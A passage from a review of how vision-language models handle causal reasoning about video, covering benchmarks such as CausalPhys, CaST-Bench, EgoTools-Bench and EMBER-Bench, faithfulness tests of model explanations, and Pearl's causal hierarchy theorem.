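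All four models stated more of the graph's links on perception questions than on questions in any other domain, although their accuracy was often similar across domains. They also named more of the nodes on perception questions. GPT-4o mentioned 77% of the nodes on these questions and 59% on anticipation questions, where the graph may include an event that has not happened yet. The link scores on anticipation may therefore be lower partly because the models didn't mention some of the nodes.

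### Does training on causal explanations help?

Tang and colleagues also tried to improve a model by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In their method, Causal Rationale-informed Fine-Tuning (CRFT), GPT-4o receives the question, the picture, the right answer and the causal graph, and writes an explanation that follows the graph. The VLM then learns to produce both the explanation and the answer. If *L*ᵣ is its error on the words of the explanation and *L*ₐ its error on the answer, training minimises

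0.2 *L*ᵣ + *L*ₐ.

They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 2,765 of the questions and tested it on the other 297. They also trained two comparison models, one on the answers alone and the other on free-form explanations about as long as CRFT's. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Accuracy | Nodes mentioned | Links stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Answers only | 67.6 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
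| Free-form explanations | 65.7 | 42.8 | 20.8 |
| CRFT | 70.7 | 59.7 | 25.5 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from training on similar questions. Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 14 points, and CRFT added 3 more. Those 3 points are nine of the 297 test questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. CRFT beat free-form explanations by 15 questions, which is somewhat better evidence that the content of the explanations matters.

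*Physics Context Builders* (2025) also shows that a small VLM can improve on causal questions by training on questions and answers alone, without causal explanations. When PaliGemma-3B was trained on CLEVRER, its per-question accuracy between the first and third pass through the training data rose from 52.9% to 69.0% on explanatory questions and from 15.3% to 41.0% on counterfactual ones.

The explanations changed more clearly. After training on answers alone, Qwen2-VL-7B answered far more questions correctly but stated fewer than half as many causal links as before. This may only mean that the model had become less likely to explain its answers. CRFT prevented that drop, but it raised the link score only 4 points above the untrained model's and did not increase the number of nodes mentioned. Some of those 4 points could come from learning how the annotators describe things, because the training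 explanations and the metric both come from the annotators' graphs.

Tang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 write all the explanations instead of GPT-4o. The wording was quite different, but the trained model scored nearly the same, with 71.3% accuracy and 26.7% of links stated, so the gains do not depend on GPT-4o's style. However, both teachers worked from the same graphs, so the comparison does not show whether the causal links produced the gains. A useful control would keep the nodes and descriptions but rearrange the arrows before the teacher writes the explanations.

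CRFT's benefits carried over to PhysBench, a separate benchmark of physical understanding, where overall accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.3% and accuracy on relationships from 73.0% to 81.1%. Tang and colleagues did not report how the two comparison models scored on PhysBench, so training on answers alone might have helped as much.

CausalPhys describes CRFT as effective for several models but reports results only for Qwen2-VL-7B. The largest reported gains are in the anticipation domain. The 297 test questions are spread over 16 subcategories, an average of about 19 each, which is too few to rank the subcategories reliably.

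### Finding the evidence in the video

In *CaST-Bench*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask models to mark the evidence in the video as well as answer the question. A causal graph does not show where a model found that evidence. The benchmark has 2,066 questions about 1,015 videos of everyday scenes with several people. The videos are about 14 seconds long on average.

In one video, a child on a green balance bike stops moving, and the model has to explain why. Somebody crouches beside the child and does something to the child's shoe, so the bike stays where it is. Zhang, Pan and colleagues call this cause and effect a causal chain, and the chains contain 2.4 pieces of evidence on average. For each piece, the model has to give a start and end time and draw a box around the person or object for every second.

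Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and chains from descriptions that human annotators had corrected. Zhang, Pan and colleagues then removed questions that a language model could answer without the video. They also blacked out the evidence in each video and removed questions that a VLM could still answer. After a final human review, about 40% of the original questions remained.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues score the evidence for each object by multiplying its overlap in time by the overlap of its boxes. If the true evidence runs from second 1 to second 8 and the model marks seconds 3 to 10, the two periods share five of the nine seconds they cover together, an overlap of 56%. If the true and predicted boxes overlap by half during the shared seconds, the object's score is 0.56 × 0.5, or 28%. The model's score for the question is the average over all objects in the chain, with zero for any it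 missed. They count an answer as faithful if it is right and this average is at least 10%, and as spurious if it is right but none of the model's evidence reaches 10%.

| Model | Right answers | Overlap in time | Overlap in time and space | Faithful answers | Spurious answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3 | 21.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.3 | 26.6 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
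| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.3 | 11.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 42.3 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 44.5 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 44.0 |

People answered 91.9% of the questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 23.1% correctly without the video, and random guessing would get 16.7%. The models that answered the most questions correctly were not the best at locating evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro got more answers right than GPT-5, but only 15% of its right answers were faithful, compared with 27% of GPT-5's.

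"Spurious" is probably too strong a word for most of these answers. If Gemini 2.5 Pro got the answer from the video on some questions and did no better than its blind score on the rest, about 15 of its 50 points came from the wording or from luck. Even if all 15 were among the spurious answers, the video would have helped with the other 27 points of spurious answers. The filter also supports this, since it kept only questions that a VLM had failed to answer with the evidence blacked out. Many of these answers therefore probably depended on the right part of the video, although the model could not say where it was.

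Marking the evidence is also difficult in itself. InternVL2.5 sometimes copied the placeholders from the instructions instead of giving coordinates. The instructions require boxes in whole numbers but don't specify whether to use pixels or a relative scale, so a model that picked the right person but used the wrong scale could score zero. This would also lower its timing score, because the scoring program counts an object's timing only if its boxes overlap with those of a true object.

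Giving the models the evidence is a better test of what limits them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 46.0% right when it answered directly, 50.3% when it first wrote its own causal chain, and 75.6% when it was given a description of the true chain. GPT-5's scores under the same three conditions were 43.9%, 46.3% and 71.9%. Zhang, Pan and colleagues had a language model remove from the descriptions anything that gave away the answer.

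Giving Gemini the true chain therefore closed about 60% of the gap between its usual score and the human score. Finding the relevant events was evidently a larger part of the difficulty than drawing the right conclusion from them. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because a model given only the two or three events that matter no longer has to work out which ones matter. *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (2026) found a similar effect with still images, where supplying a causal graph made the models' reasoning more consistent.

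### Where the answers went wrong

CaST-Bench uses three kinds of wrong option, so the models' errors show what misled them. One option comes from a language model given only the question, another describes something visible in the video but irrelevant to the question, and the others change one detail of another option. When the models were wrong, they most often chose the option that sounded plausible from the question alone, and least often the irrelevant detail from the video.

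Visible details could still mislead the models. Asked how customers in a shop knew where to queue, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed to arrows on the floor. The arrows were there, but they marked product sections, and the customers were following other people in the queue. Gemini had described the scene correctly but picked the wrong cause. InternVL3.5 answered a question about another video wrongly because it misperceived the scene. Its explanation was coherent, but it claimed that a barrier was coming down towards a pedestrian when the barrier was not moving at that point.

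On CaST-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.8% on explanatory questions, 51.4% on predictive ones and 34.5% on counterfactual ones. It scored 55.0% on the fourth type, which asks about things like a person's job or relationship to somebody else. These questions also require inference, so CaST-Bench, like CausalPhys, has no plain descriptive questions for comparison. Counterfactual questions were the hardest for all four models with scores by type, but there are no human or blind scores by type, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves.

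The wording of one counterfactual question suggests that this matters. The question is what would have happened if the pedestrian near the barrier had not looked ahead. The correct option is that they would have walked into the path of "the moving car", and a wrong one is the same except that it says "the silver car". According to the benchmark's notes, the silver car was also moving, though not where the pedestrian was heading. A model could work out what would have happened and still answer incorrectly because it mistook which car an option meant.

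### One change or two

*DMC-CF* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactual reasoning with yes/no questions about 1,614 real videos. Annotators described a change to the events and an outcome that would follow from it. Software then replaced the change with something already true in the video to produce matching questions whose answer is no. The harder set adds a second condition that either prevents the outcome or leaves it unchanged.

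Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 87.3% of the questions with one change, but only 63.3% of those with a second condition. GPT-5.2 fell from 75.2% to 55.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini's 87.3% shows that a recent model can answer many simple counterfactual questions about real video, at least when there are only two answers to choose from. GPT-5.5's results on ContPhy were consistent with this.

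The drop with a second condition is harder to interpret because errors in the answer key may explain some of it. A VLM built the causal graphs for these questions and wrote the new conditions, and the software took the answers from those graphs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked 50 of the questions by hand for reliance on the video and for invented details, but they did not check whether the answers were right.

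Their results also show why accuracy on one kind of answer can mislead. The version of Qwen3-VL that answers without a long reasoning step got 92.4% of the one-change questions right when the answer was no, more than any other model, but only 42.8% when the answer was yes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that it tends to say no whenever the premise contradicts the video, which would look like good counterfactual reasoning on the half of the questions where no is correct.

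### Does the explanation show how the model got its answer?

A more general objection to both CausalPhys and CaST-Bench is that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model may have reached the answer some other way and then produced an explanation that fits. A correct causal graph would then show that the model can write a good explanation, but not that it used that explanation to reach its answer.

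*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' explanations mention the objects that affect their answers. It used about 5,300 pairs of images, each made up of an image and a copy with one object edited out. If removing a backpack makes a model much less sure of its answer, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. The eight VLMs tested did not do this reliably, and sometimes left out an object that had a large effect while mentioning one that had little. Explanations written after the answer matched these effects better than reasoning written before it. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the steps of models' reasoning and found the visual steps unfaithful. They attribute this to training that rewards models for including visual evidence without checking whether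 it is correct.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy show that a model can cite a correctly placed box that its answer doesn't depend on. Blacking out the regions a model had cited changed some of its answers on CLEVRER, but made almost no difference on the real videos of NExT-QA. There, it turned 2.3% of the right answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.1% for areas of the same size elsewhere, although a separate object detector generally agreed with the cited boxes. One reason is that the models cited two frames, while the object was visible in most of the others. When they hid the object in every frame, 10.2% of the right answers changed, compared with 5.5% for the control, which shows that the object mattered to the answer even though the cited moment did not.

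These results limit what a score for written reasoning can show about a model's inner workings, but the score is still useful to anyone relying on the explanation. If GPT-5 gives the right answer but points to the wrong person, a user checking the video will be misled, whatever GPT-5 did internally. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how well they identify evidence. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69.3% of questions about images correctly and Qwen3.6-27B answered 73.6%, but their scores for identifying the right evidence were 0.35 and 0.65 out of 1.

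Letting the judge see the picture would help CausalPhys. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates the steps of an explanation that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, and uses VLMs to check the descriptions against the image. Such a judge could catch a model that assumes a screw has a cross-shaped head and reports it as seen, provided the head is actually a different shape. If the assumption is right, only a test that changes the picture can expose it, for example by replacing the screws with hexagonal ones and checking whether the model still chooses the Phillips screwdriver.

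## First-person tests of 2026: object states, tools and long action sequences

Some first-person benchmarks of 2026, unlike CausalPhys and CaST-Bench, score perception and causal inference separately on the same kinds of everyday action. The strongest models often do as well on causal questions as on perceptual ones, and sometimes clearly better.

### Current states, next states and causes

*EgoCoT-Bench* has 3,172 questions about 351 clips of cooking, assembly and other manual work. A language model worded the questions using graphs of the objects, hands, actions and states in each clip, and people checked both the graphs and the questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

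The questions form four groups of three tasks. In the perception group, a model must identify which object the person is handling, which hand is on which object, or an object's current state. In the predictive and causal group, it must predict an object's next state or the person's next action, or identify the recent action that caused a change. The other two groups cover recalling earlier moments and longer reasoning about the task. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the first two groups and four of their tasks.

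| Model | Perception group | Causal group | Current state | Next state | Next action | Cause of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 67.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 87.0 | 67.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 84.7 | 64.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 72.4 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.9 | 77.0 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| People | 96.1 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 95.0 |

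All 19 models scored higher on the causal group than on the perception group, while people did equally well on both. Qwen3.5-Plus trailed people by 24 points on perception and 18 on the causal group, the opposite of the usual gap.

This reversal depends on the mix of tasks. Judging by the reported percentages, more than half of the perception questions are about which object the person is handling, and Qwen3.5-Plus got only 68.3% of these right. About two fifths of the causal questions are about an object's next state, the easiest task in the group. Without the next-state questions, Qwen3.5-Plus would score about 73% on the causal group and GPT-5.1 about 69%, nearly the same as their perception scores.

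Next-state questions may also be easy to guess. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an older model, got 62.2% of them right but only 35.1% of the questions about the object in use. In EgoTaskQA, the property that would change could often be guessed from the verb, and something similar could be true here. The paper doesn't report a blind baseline, in which a model answers without seeing the video, that would show whether it is.

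The closest comparison is between questions about an object's current state and questions about the action that changed it. Both Qwen3.5 models scored 11 points lower on the cause than on the state, while people scored 2 points lower. GPT-5.1 scored 6 points lower on the cause, which could be chance, and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same on both. So some models do show a modest gap between describing and explaining when the questions are about similar things.

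The hardest task, in the longer-reasoning group, requires following an object through the clip according to its role in the person's goal. The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 45.3%, compared with 92.0% for people. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 9.1%, far below chance, so something about the wrong options must have regularly led it to choose them.

Each question also comes with a reference explanation. A language model scored how well the tested models' reasoning matched it, from 0 to 5, and a right answer with a score of 2 or less counts as spurious. Only 4.3% of GPT-5.2's right answers and 9.1% of Qwen3.5-Plus's were spurious. The corresponding figure for GPT-5 on CaST-Bench was about 71%, but there models had to mark the evidence with times and boxes. Models seem to be much better at describing the evidence in words than at locating it, although the two benchmarks use different videos.

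Explanations for right answers were no worse on causal questions than on perception questions. For GPT-5.1, 1.8% of right answers in the causal group were spurious, compared with 5.4% in the perception group. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the figures were nearly equal, at 7.7% and 7.4%.

### Why this tool?

Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EgoTools*, found a larger reversal among the best models. They recorded 100 hours of people using tools and set aside 40 of them for EgoTools-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, mostly about kitchens. With eight options per question, chance is 12.5%. The questions fall into four tracks:

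- Affordance and causality (363 questions) covers why a person chose or switched tools, what a tool can do, and what an action makes possible or brings about.
- Perception and grounding (236) covers which tools and objects are in view, how many there are, and what state they are in.
- Procedural dynamics (222) covers the order of the steps and how one leads into the next.
- Spatial reasoning (179) covers how hands, tools and objects are placed relative to one another.

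The table gives accuracy in per cent for eight of the 17 models and for people.

| Model | Affordance and causality | Perception | Procedure | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7 | 51.7 | 72.1 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 | 50.0 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.1 | 44.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| GLM4.1V-Thinking | 46.1 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.1 | 45.9 | 57.1 | 55.4 |
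| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.8 | 45.9 | 53.4 | 53.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 43.1 | 45.9 | 50.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.6 | 35.6 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| People | 82.1 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 82.7 |

All three Gemini models scored lowest on the perception track. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18 points lower on perception than on affordance and causality, whereas people scored 3 points higher on perception. The model trailed people by 34 points on perception and by 12 on causality.

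The 14 freely downloadable models show no such pattern. Affordance and causality was the lowest-scoring track for six of them, spatial reasoning for four, perception for three and procedure for one. For each model except Qwen2-VL-7B, the perception score was within 4 points of the affordance and causality score.

The reversal therefore comes from what the Gemini models do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Qwen3-VL-8B by 24 points on affordance and causality but by only 6 on perception. It also had sound and one frame per second, or about 250 frames for an average clip, while Qwen3-VL-8B had 64 frames and no sound. But extra frames should help at least as much with perception. A more likely reason is that Gemini knows more about what tools are for, which can help it explain why somebody switched tools but not count the spoons on the counter.

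Such knowledge does not require the video, and a model can often guess the benchmark's answers without it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 42.7% without any video and 51.7% with the frames in order, so about 77% of its margin over chance came from the text. From the text alone, it did nearly as well on perception questions (36.1%) as on affordance and causality (39.0%), so easier guessing does not explain the reversal for this model. Gemini might guess much better on the causal track, but Tian and colleagues report no scores for it without video. Shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on affordance and causality by only 2 points, so the model made little use of the order of events in those questions.

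Flaws in the answer key are unlikely to have favoured the causal track. Five annotators who answered a sample of questions without seeing the key agreed with it 86.5% of the time on affordance and causality, compared with 89.8% across all questions.

Training narrowed the perception gap considerably. Tian and colleagues trained only the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, using about 185,000 examples from the other 60 hours. The model's perception score rose from 45.9% to 59.7%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and its score on affordance and causality rose from 46.1% to 55.4%. The visual encoder evidently already supplied useful information that the language part had not been using, much as Kim and colleagues found with questions about speed. Some of the gain could also come from learning which answers are common in these settings.

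(They report that the spatial score fell to 44.4% and that overall accuracy rose to 60.9%, but these figures do not fit together. With the benchmark's question counts, the four track scores average 57.3%. A spatial score of 64.4% would give almost exactly the reported total, so the fall may be a misprint.)

In *EgoOmniWorld*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the same direction with a newer model. They sorted questions by whether the answer is a single state, one relation (such as an action's effect), a chain of relations, or a loop in which the result of an action changes what the person does next. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 54.7%, 60.3%, 66.4% and 69.3% on these types, in that order, so single states were the hardest. The scores of two Qwen models that are not freely downloadable rose in the same order.

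This is weaker evidence than EgoTools-Bench. Nearly half of the single-relation questions are about what the person perceives, which is hardly a causal relation. A question about a chain of events also has to describe some of those events, which may help a model answer it. Language models wrote the questions and graded the answers, and people reviewed only a random sample of the questions.

### Telling a model where and when to look

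If perception is the weak point, pointing a model to the right objects and moments should help. Nagrani, Uijlings and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Minerva-Ego* with 1,160 five-option questions about 156 kitchen videos lasting from ten seconds to 75 minutes. One question asks which object the person touches third after taking the oil and opening a drawer. Annotators wrote out the steps leading to each answer, with the times and objects involved.

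With 64 frames per video, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40.1% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 37.6%, compared with 91.8% for people and 20% for chance. Gemini's score rose to 44.5% with 256 frames and 49.8% with 1,024. It scored 27.5% without any frames, so guessing accounts for less of its score here than in EgoTools-Bench.

The questions are not divided into descriptive and causal ones, so the models' performance on the two cannot be compared. But Nagrani and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning of four models for accurate perception, correct timing, logic and completeness. Every model scored lowest on perception, while scores for logic and completeness were high. The models mentioned only 20% to 50% of the objects that the annotators considered relevant.

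One of the printed errors is GPT-5's answer to an explanatory question about why a green and white mat moved. The person had picked it up at 48 seconds. GPT-5 detected a vacuum cleaner near the mat at 50 seconds but found no frame in which anybody lifted the mat, so it answered that the vacuum cleaner had pulled it. That is a sensible inference from incomplete evidence, but it would count as a failure to find the cause in an accuracy score.

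Nagrani and colleagues based their hints for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the objects named in the annotators' steps. For the "where" hints, they circled those objects in the frames and wrote their names beside them. For the "when" hints, they filled the model's 256 frames first with moments when the objects were visible. The "where" hints raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.3%, the "when" hints to 47.4%, and both together to 50.3%.

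Even with both hints, Gemini remained 41 points behind people. The hints closed about 12% of the gap, whereas a written description of the relevant events closed about 60% on CaST-Bench. Pointing out where the relevant events are seems to help much less than describing them, although the questions and videos differ too much for an exact comparison. Writing names in the picture may also have given away some answers, since the answer is often an object.

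Hints that do not depend on the annotators' work had a smaller effect. Gemini listed the objects worth finding, and a detection program then searched for them. Choosing frames this way and adding the names raised accuracy to 47.0%, but also circling the detected objects lowered it to 44.2%. The detector found something in only 26% of the frames.

Another obstacle is that some models rely more on the hands than on the object. Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, digitally erased either the hands or the handled object from kitchen clips and tested how well people and models identified the action. People's accuracy fell from 73.6% to 63.9% without the object but only to 70.5% without the hands. The accuracy of LaViLa, a fairly small model trained only on first-person video, fell more without the hands (from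 18.5% to 10.3%) than without the object (to 12.7%).

A model of this kind may recognise a movement but not its effect. On a separate test with five options, LaViLa identified how an object's state had changed between two pictures only 24.7% of the time. After Tateno and colleagues trained the same type of model to use both hands and objects, it scored 30.0%. LLaVA-Video-7B, which was trained on many other kinds of video, relied more on objects, as people do. The bias therefore probably does not extend to large general models.

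### Predicting a scene from a list of actions

*EXPLORE-Bench* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a picture of the starting scene and a written list of everything the person then does. The model must describe the final scene, but it doesn't have to recognise the actions itself. The 1,157 lists come from real first-person videos and contain 11 to 694 actions each, with an average of 113. A list might include opening a drawer, taking out a knife, cutting an onion and putting the knife in the sink.

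Each final scene has a checked list of objects, their attributes (including state) and their relations, such as one object lying under another. Software measures how well the description covers the objects, giving a score *O* from 0 to 100. A language model then rates the attributes, *A*, and the relations, *R*, from 0 to 5. The total is

0.25*O* + 0.35 × 20*A* + 0.40 × 20*R*.

On a sample of 100 scenes, people averaged 71.4 for objects, 2.51 for attributes and 2.95 for relations, which gives a combined score of about 59. This score is not a percentage of correct answers, and guessing has no fixed expected score. The table shows how the combined score changes with the number of actions in the same sample.

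| | 11–99 actions | 100–199 actions | 200–694 actions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.6 | 57.9 | 51.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 53.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.2 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.4 | 48.4 | 47.0 | 48.8 |

The best model scored 7 points below people overall. On the longest lists the gap shrank to 3.5 points, mostly because people did worse, but only 11 of the 100 scenes have lists that long. Over all 1,157 scenes, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 2 points lower on the longest lists than on the shortest, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking scored 8 points lower.

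Models probably score almost as well after 300 actions as after 50 because much of the credit is for things that no action changed. Each scene has about 20 listed objects, and a model can describe many of them from the starting picture. Scoring a description of the starting picture alone would show how much of the total depends on the actions.

The 20 extra videos that Yu and colleagues recorded support this reading. In each, the actions lead to a mishap or a hazard, such as a falling object or a tap left running, and annotators marked the states that reveal it. On the whole scene, GPT-5.2 scored 69.9 and people scored 80.3. On the marked states alone, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.10 out of 5, or 62%, and people averaged 4.65, or 93%. The gap was about three times as large on the marked states, even though these videos average only 17 actions each. The figures are rough because there are only 20 videos.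 GPT-5.2 was given the actions in writing, so failing to recognise them cannot explain its errors.

Working step by step helped in only one form. Turning on a model's thinking mode did not consistently raise its score. Keye-VL-1.5-8B gained 6 points, but Ovis2.5-9B lost 3. Yu and colleagues then divided the action lists into segments and had Qwen3-VL-8B predict the scene after each segment in turn. When it made these predictions within a single answer, its score dropped because it described what had changed and left out what had stayed the same. The drop is partly a fault of the scoring, since listing the changes correctly is the harder part of the task.

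When the model received the actions one segment of ten at a time and had to write a full description after each, its score on the longest lists rose from 48.0 to 51.4. With segments of more than 25 actions, it scored lower than when it answered directly. The method takes many rounds, 30 for a list of 300 actions, and some of the gain may come from the much longer descriptions the model produced.

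### Acting on what happened earlier

*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models can use the consequences of an earlier event that is no longer visible. In its 189 recorded household tasks, the person doing the task may make a mistake that needs correcting, or someone else may move an object. Predictive questions ask what the person should do next. Explanatory questions give that action and ask which of four earlier clips shows the event that made it necessary.

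Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of 16 models, correctly answered 58.4% of the predictive questions and 71.5% of the explanatory ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 44.2% and 53.6%. People scored 97.8% and 100%, and chance is 25% for both types. Fifteen of the 16 models did better on the explanatory questions, but these may be easier because a model can match the named action to a clip that shows the same object. On EgoCoT-Bench, the leading models were also worse at choosing or predicting the next action than at finding a cause, and on CausalVQA, predictive questions accounted for most of the gap.

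EMBER-Bench has no descriptive questions, but Cai and colleagues tested in another way whether seeing was the problem. For 151 of the predictive questions, they gave six models a written log of the completed actions as well as the video. The log raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. Adding notes on what had gone wrong and what followed from it raised accuracy by another 13.0 points.

This counts against the idea that models fail mainly because they miss the person's actions. It does not rule out a perceptual cause, because the notes may also contain facts that the log lacks, such as a spill or an object that somebody else moved. The notes helped most when the earlier event called for a change of plan, adding 18.5 points, compared with 8.1 points when the original plan still held.

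Cai and colleagues also instructed three models to first consider whether an earlier event had changed the situation and whether its effects still mattered. On the same 151 questions, this raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 47.0% to 55.0% without any new information. Qwen3.8 Flash went from 31.1% to 34.4% and Qwen3.8 27B from 31.8% to 27.8%, changes small enough to be due to chance. Gemini could therefore work out some consequences that it missed when it answered directly.

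## Is causal structure what the models lack?

Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, lists seven tasks that he considers "beyond reach of associational learning systems" (2018). Applied to video, the argument would be that a VLM learns which words go with which images and which events tend to follow which others. These associations are enough to describe a clip, but not to work out whether the cup would hold water if the person had left the tap off, because the video never shows that case and the answer requires knowing what depends on the tap. If this explains the descriptive-causal gap, then more training data of the same kind will improve the descriptions without closing the gap.

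One theorem seems to support this argument and another seems to undermine it. Both are about structural causal models.

### Two balls and three levels

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as a set of variables to be explained, background variables set outside the model, a function for each explained variable that computes it from other variables, and probabilities for the background variables. An intervention replaces one function with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

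Suppose a person rolls a red ball head-on into a blue ball at rest, and both are perfectly bouncy. If *X* is the red ball's speed and *M* is the blue ball's mass divided by the red ball's, the blue ball leaves at a speed of

*Y* = 2*X* / (1 + *M*).

Half of the blue balls weigh the same as the red one (*M* = 1) and leave the collision at the red ball's original speed. The other half weigh three times as much (*M* = 3) and leave at half that speed. The blue balls all look alike, but the person rolling the red ball knows which are heavy. They roll it at 2 or 3 metres per second, and choose the higher speed for 80% of the heavy balls and 20% of the light ones.

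In one clip the red ball arrives at 2 metres per second and the blue one leaves at 1. How fast would the blue ball have left if the red one had arrived at 3? The calculation takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden conditions. The blue ball left at half the red ball's speed, so *M* = 3.
2. Make the change. Set *X* to 3, whatever speed the person would normally have chosen.
3. Work out the result. *Y* = 2 × 3 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 metres per second.

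PhysMind and ATW answer a removal question through the steps that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) calls abduction, action and prediction.

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues link to seeing, doing and imagining. The answer for the two balls is different at each level.

| Level | Question | Answer (metres per second) |
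|---|---|---|
| Seeing | When the red ball arrives at 3, how fast does the blue ball leave on average? | 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Doing | If a machine always rolled the red ball at 3, how fast would the blue ball leave on average? | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.25 |
| Imagining | In this clip, how fast would the blue ball have left if the red one had arrived at 3? | 1.5 |

The first answer is lower than the second because the person mostly saves the fast rolls for heavy balls. A viewer who took the average from past videos would misjudge what the machine would do.

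The difference can reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an invented hospital where 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if the doctors gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug looks good because the doctors give it mainly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in those with a natural resistance to the disease.

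### What observation leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some answers at higher levels undetermined. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Suppose half of all patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is statistically unrelated to treatment. A treatment with no effect could produce these data. Bareinboim and colleagues construct another mechanism that produces exactly the same data, but in which giving everybody the treatment would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. Observing more patients would not help distinguish the two mechanisms.

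The proof assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. The assumption that matters most in practice is that nothing is known about the mechanism beyond the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since a few assumptions about what can influence what often allow causal conclusions from observational data. Where a science has established the mechanism, as Newtonian physics has for colliding balls, one can calculate the answer.

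The theorem also fits the video results less well than one might expect. On CausalVQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash trailed people by more on predictive questions than on counterfactual ones, whereas a model limited to associations should have the most trouble with counterfactual questions. A predictive question belongs to the first level as long as the clip resembles the training data, because it only asks what usually follows such a scene.

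### Causal parrots

Language models do answer many causal questions correctly, which anyone who holds Pearl's view has to explain. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggest that the models repeat causal statements from their training text. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places and working out which depends on which, or by reading it in Wikipedia. In their view, learning from the measurements is what people mean by understanding, and a language model learns only from text. Some of that text is false, which would explain why the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

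The causal hierarchy theorem requires causal assumptions from outside the data, but a language model's data can include sentences that state such assumptions, such as "altitude affects temperature". This has been called a "loop hole" in the theorem, which therefore does not prevent a language model from giving correct causal answers.

The paper's conclusion that language models "cannot be causal" is harder to defend, because it conflicts with the paper's own definition. Under that definition, a model is causal with respect to a question if it answers with the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact came from. Most people also learned about altitude and temperature from others, through a book or a teacher. A better argument is that a model which only repeats general statements would miss the details of particular cases. It could say that pouring fills cups, but miss that a particular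 cup would not have filled because it had a hole in it.

Zečević and colleagues studied language models only and left image models to later work. Repetition cannot account for everything that VLMs do now. GPT-5.5 judged 91% of CLEVRER's predictive options correctly, and no text that it might have repeated describes where the cubes in an unfamiliar clip will go. (If its training data included CLEVRER's answers, it could have repeated those.)

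### Interventions in the training data

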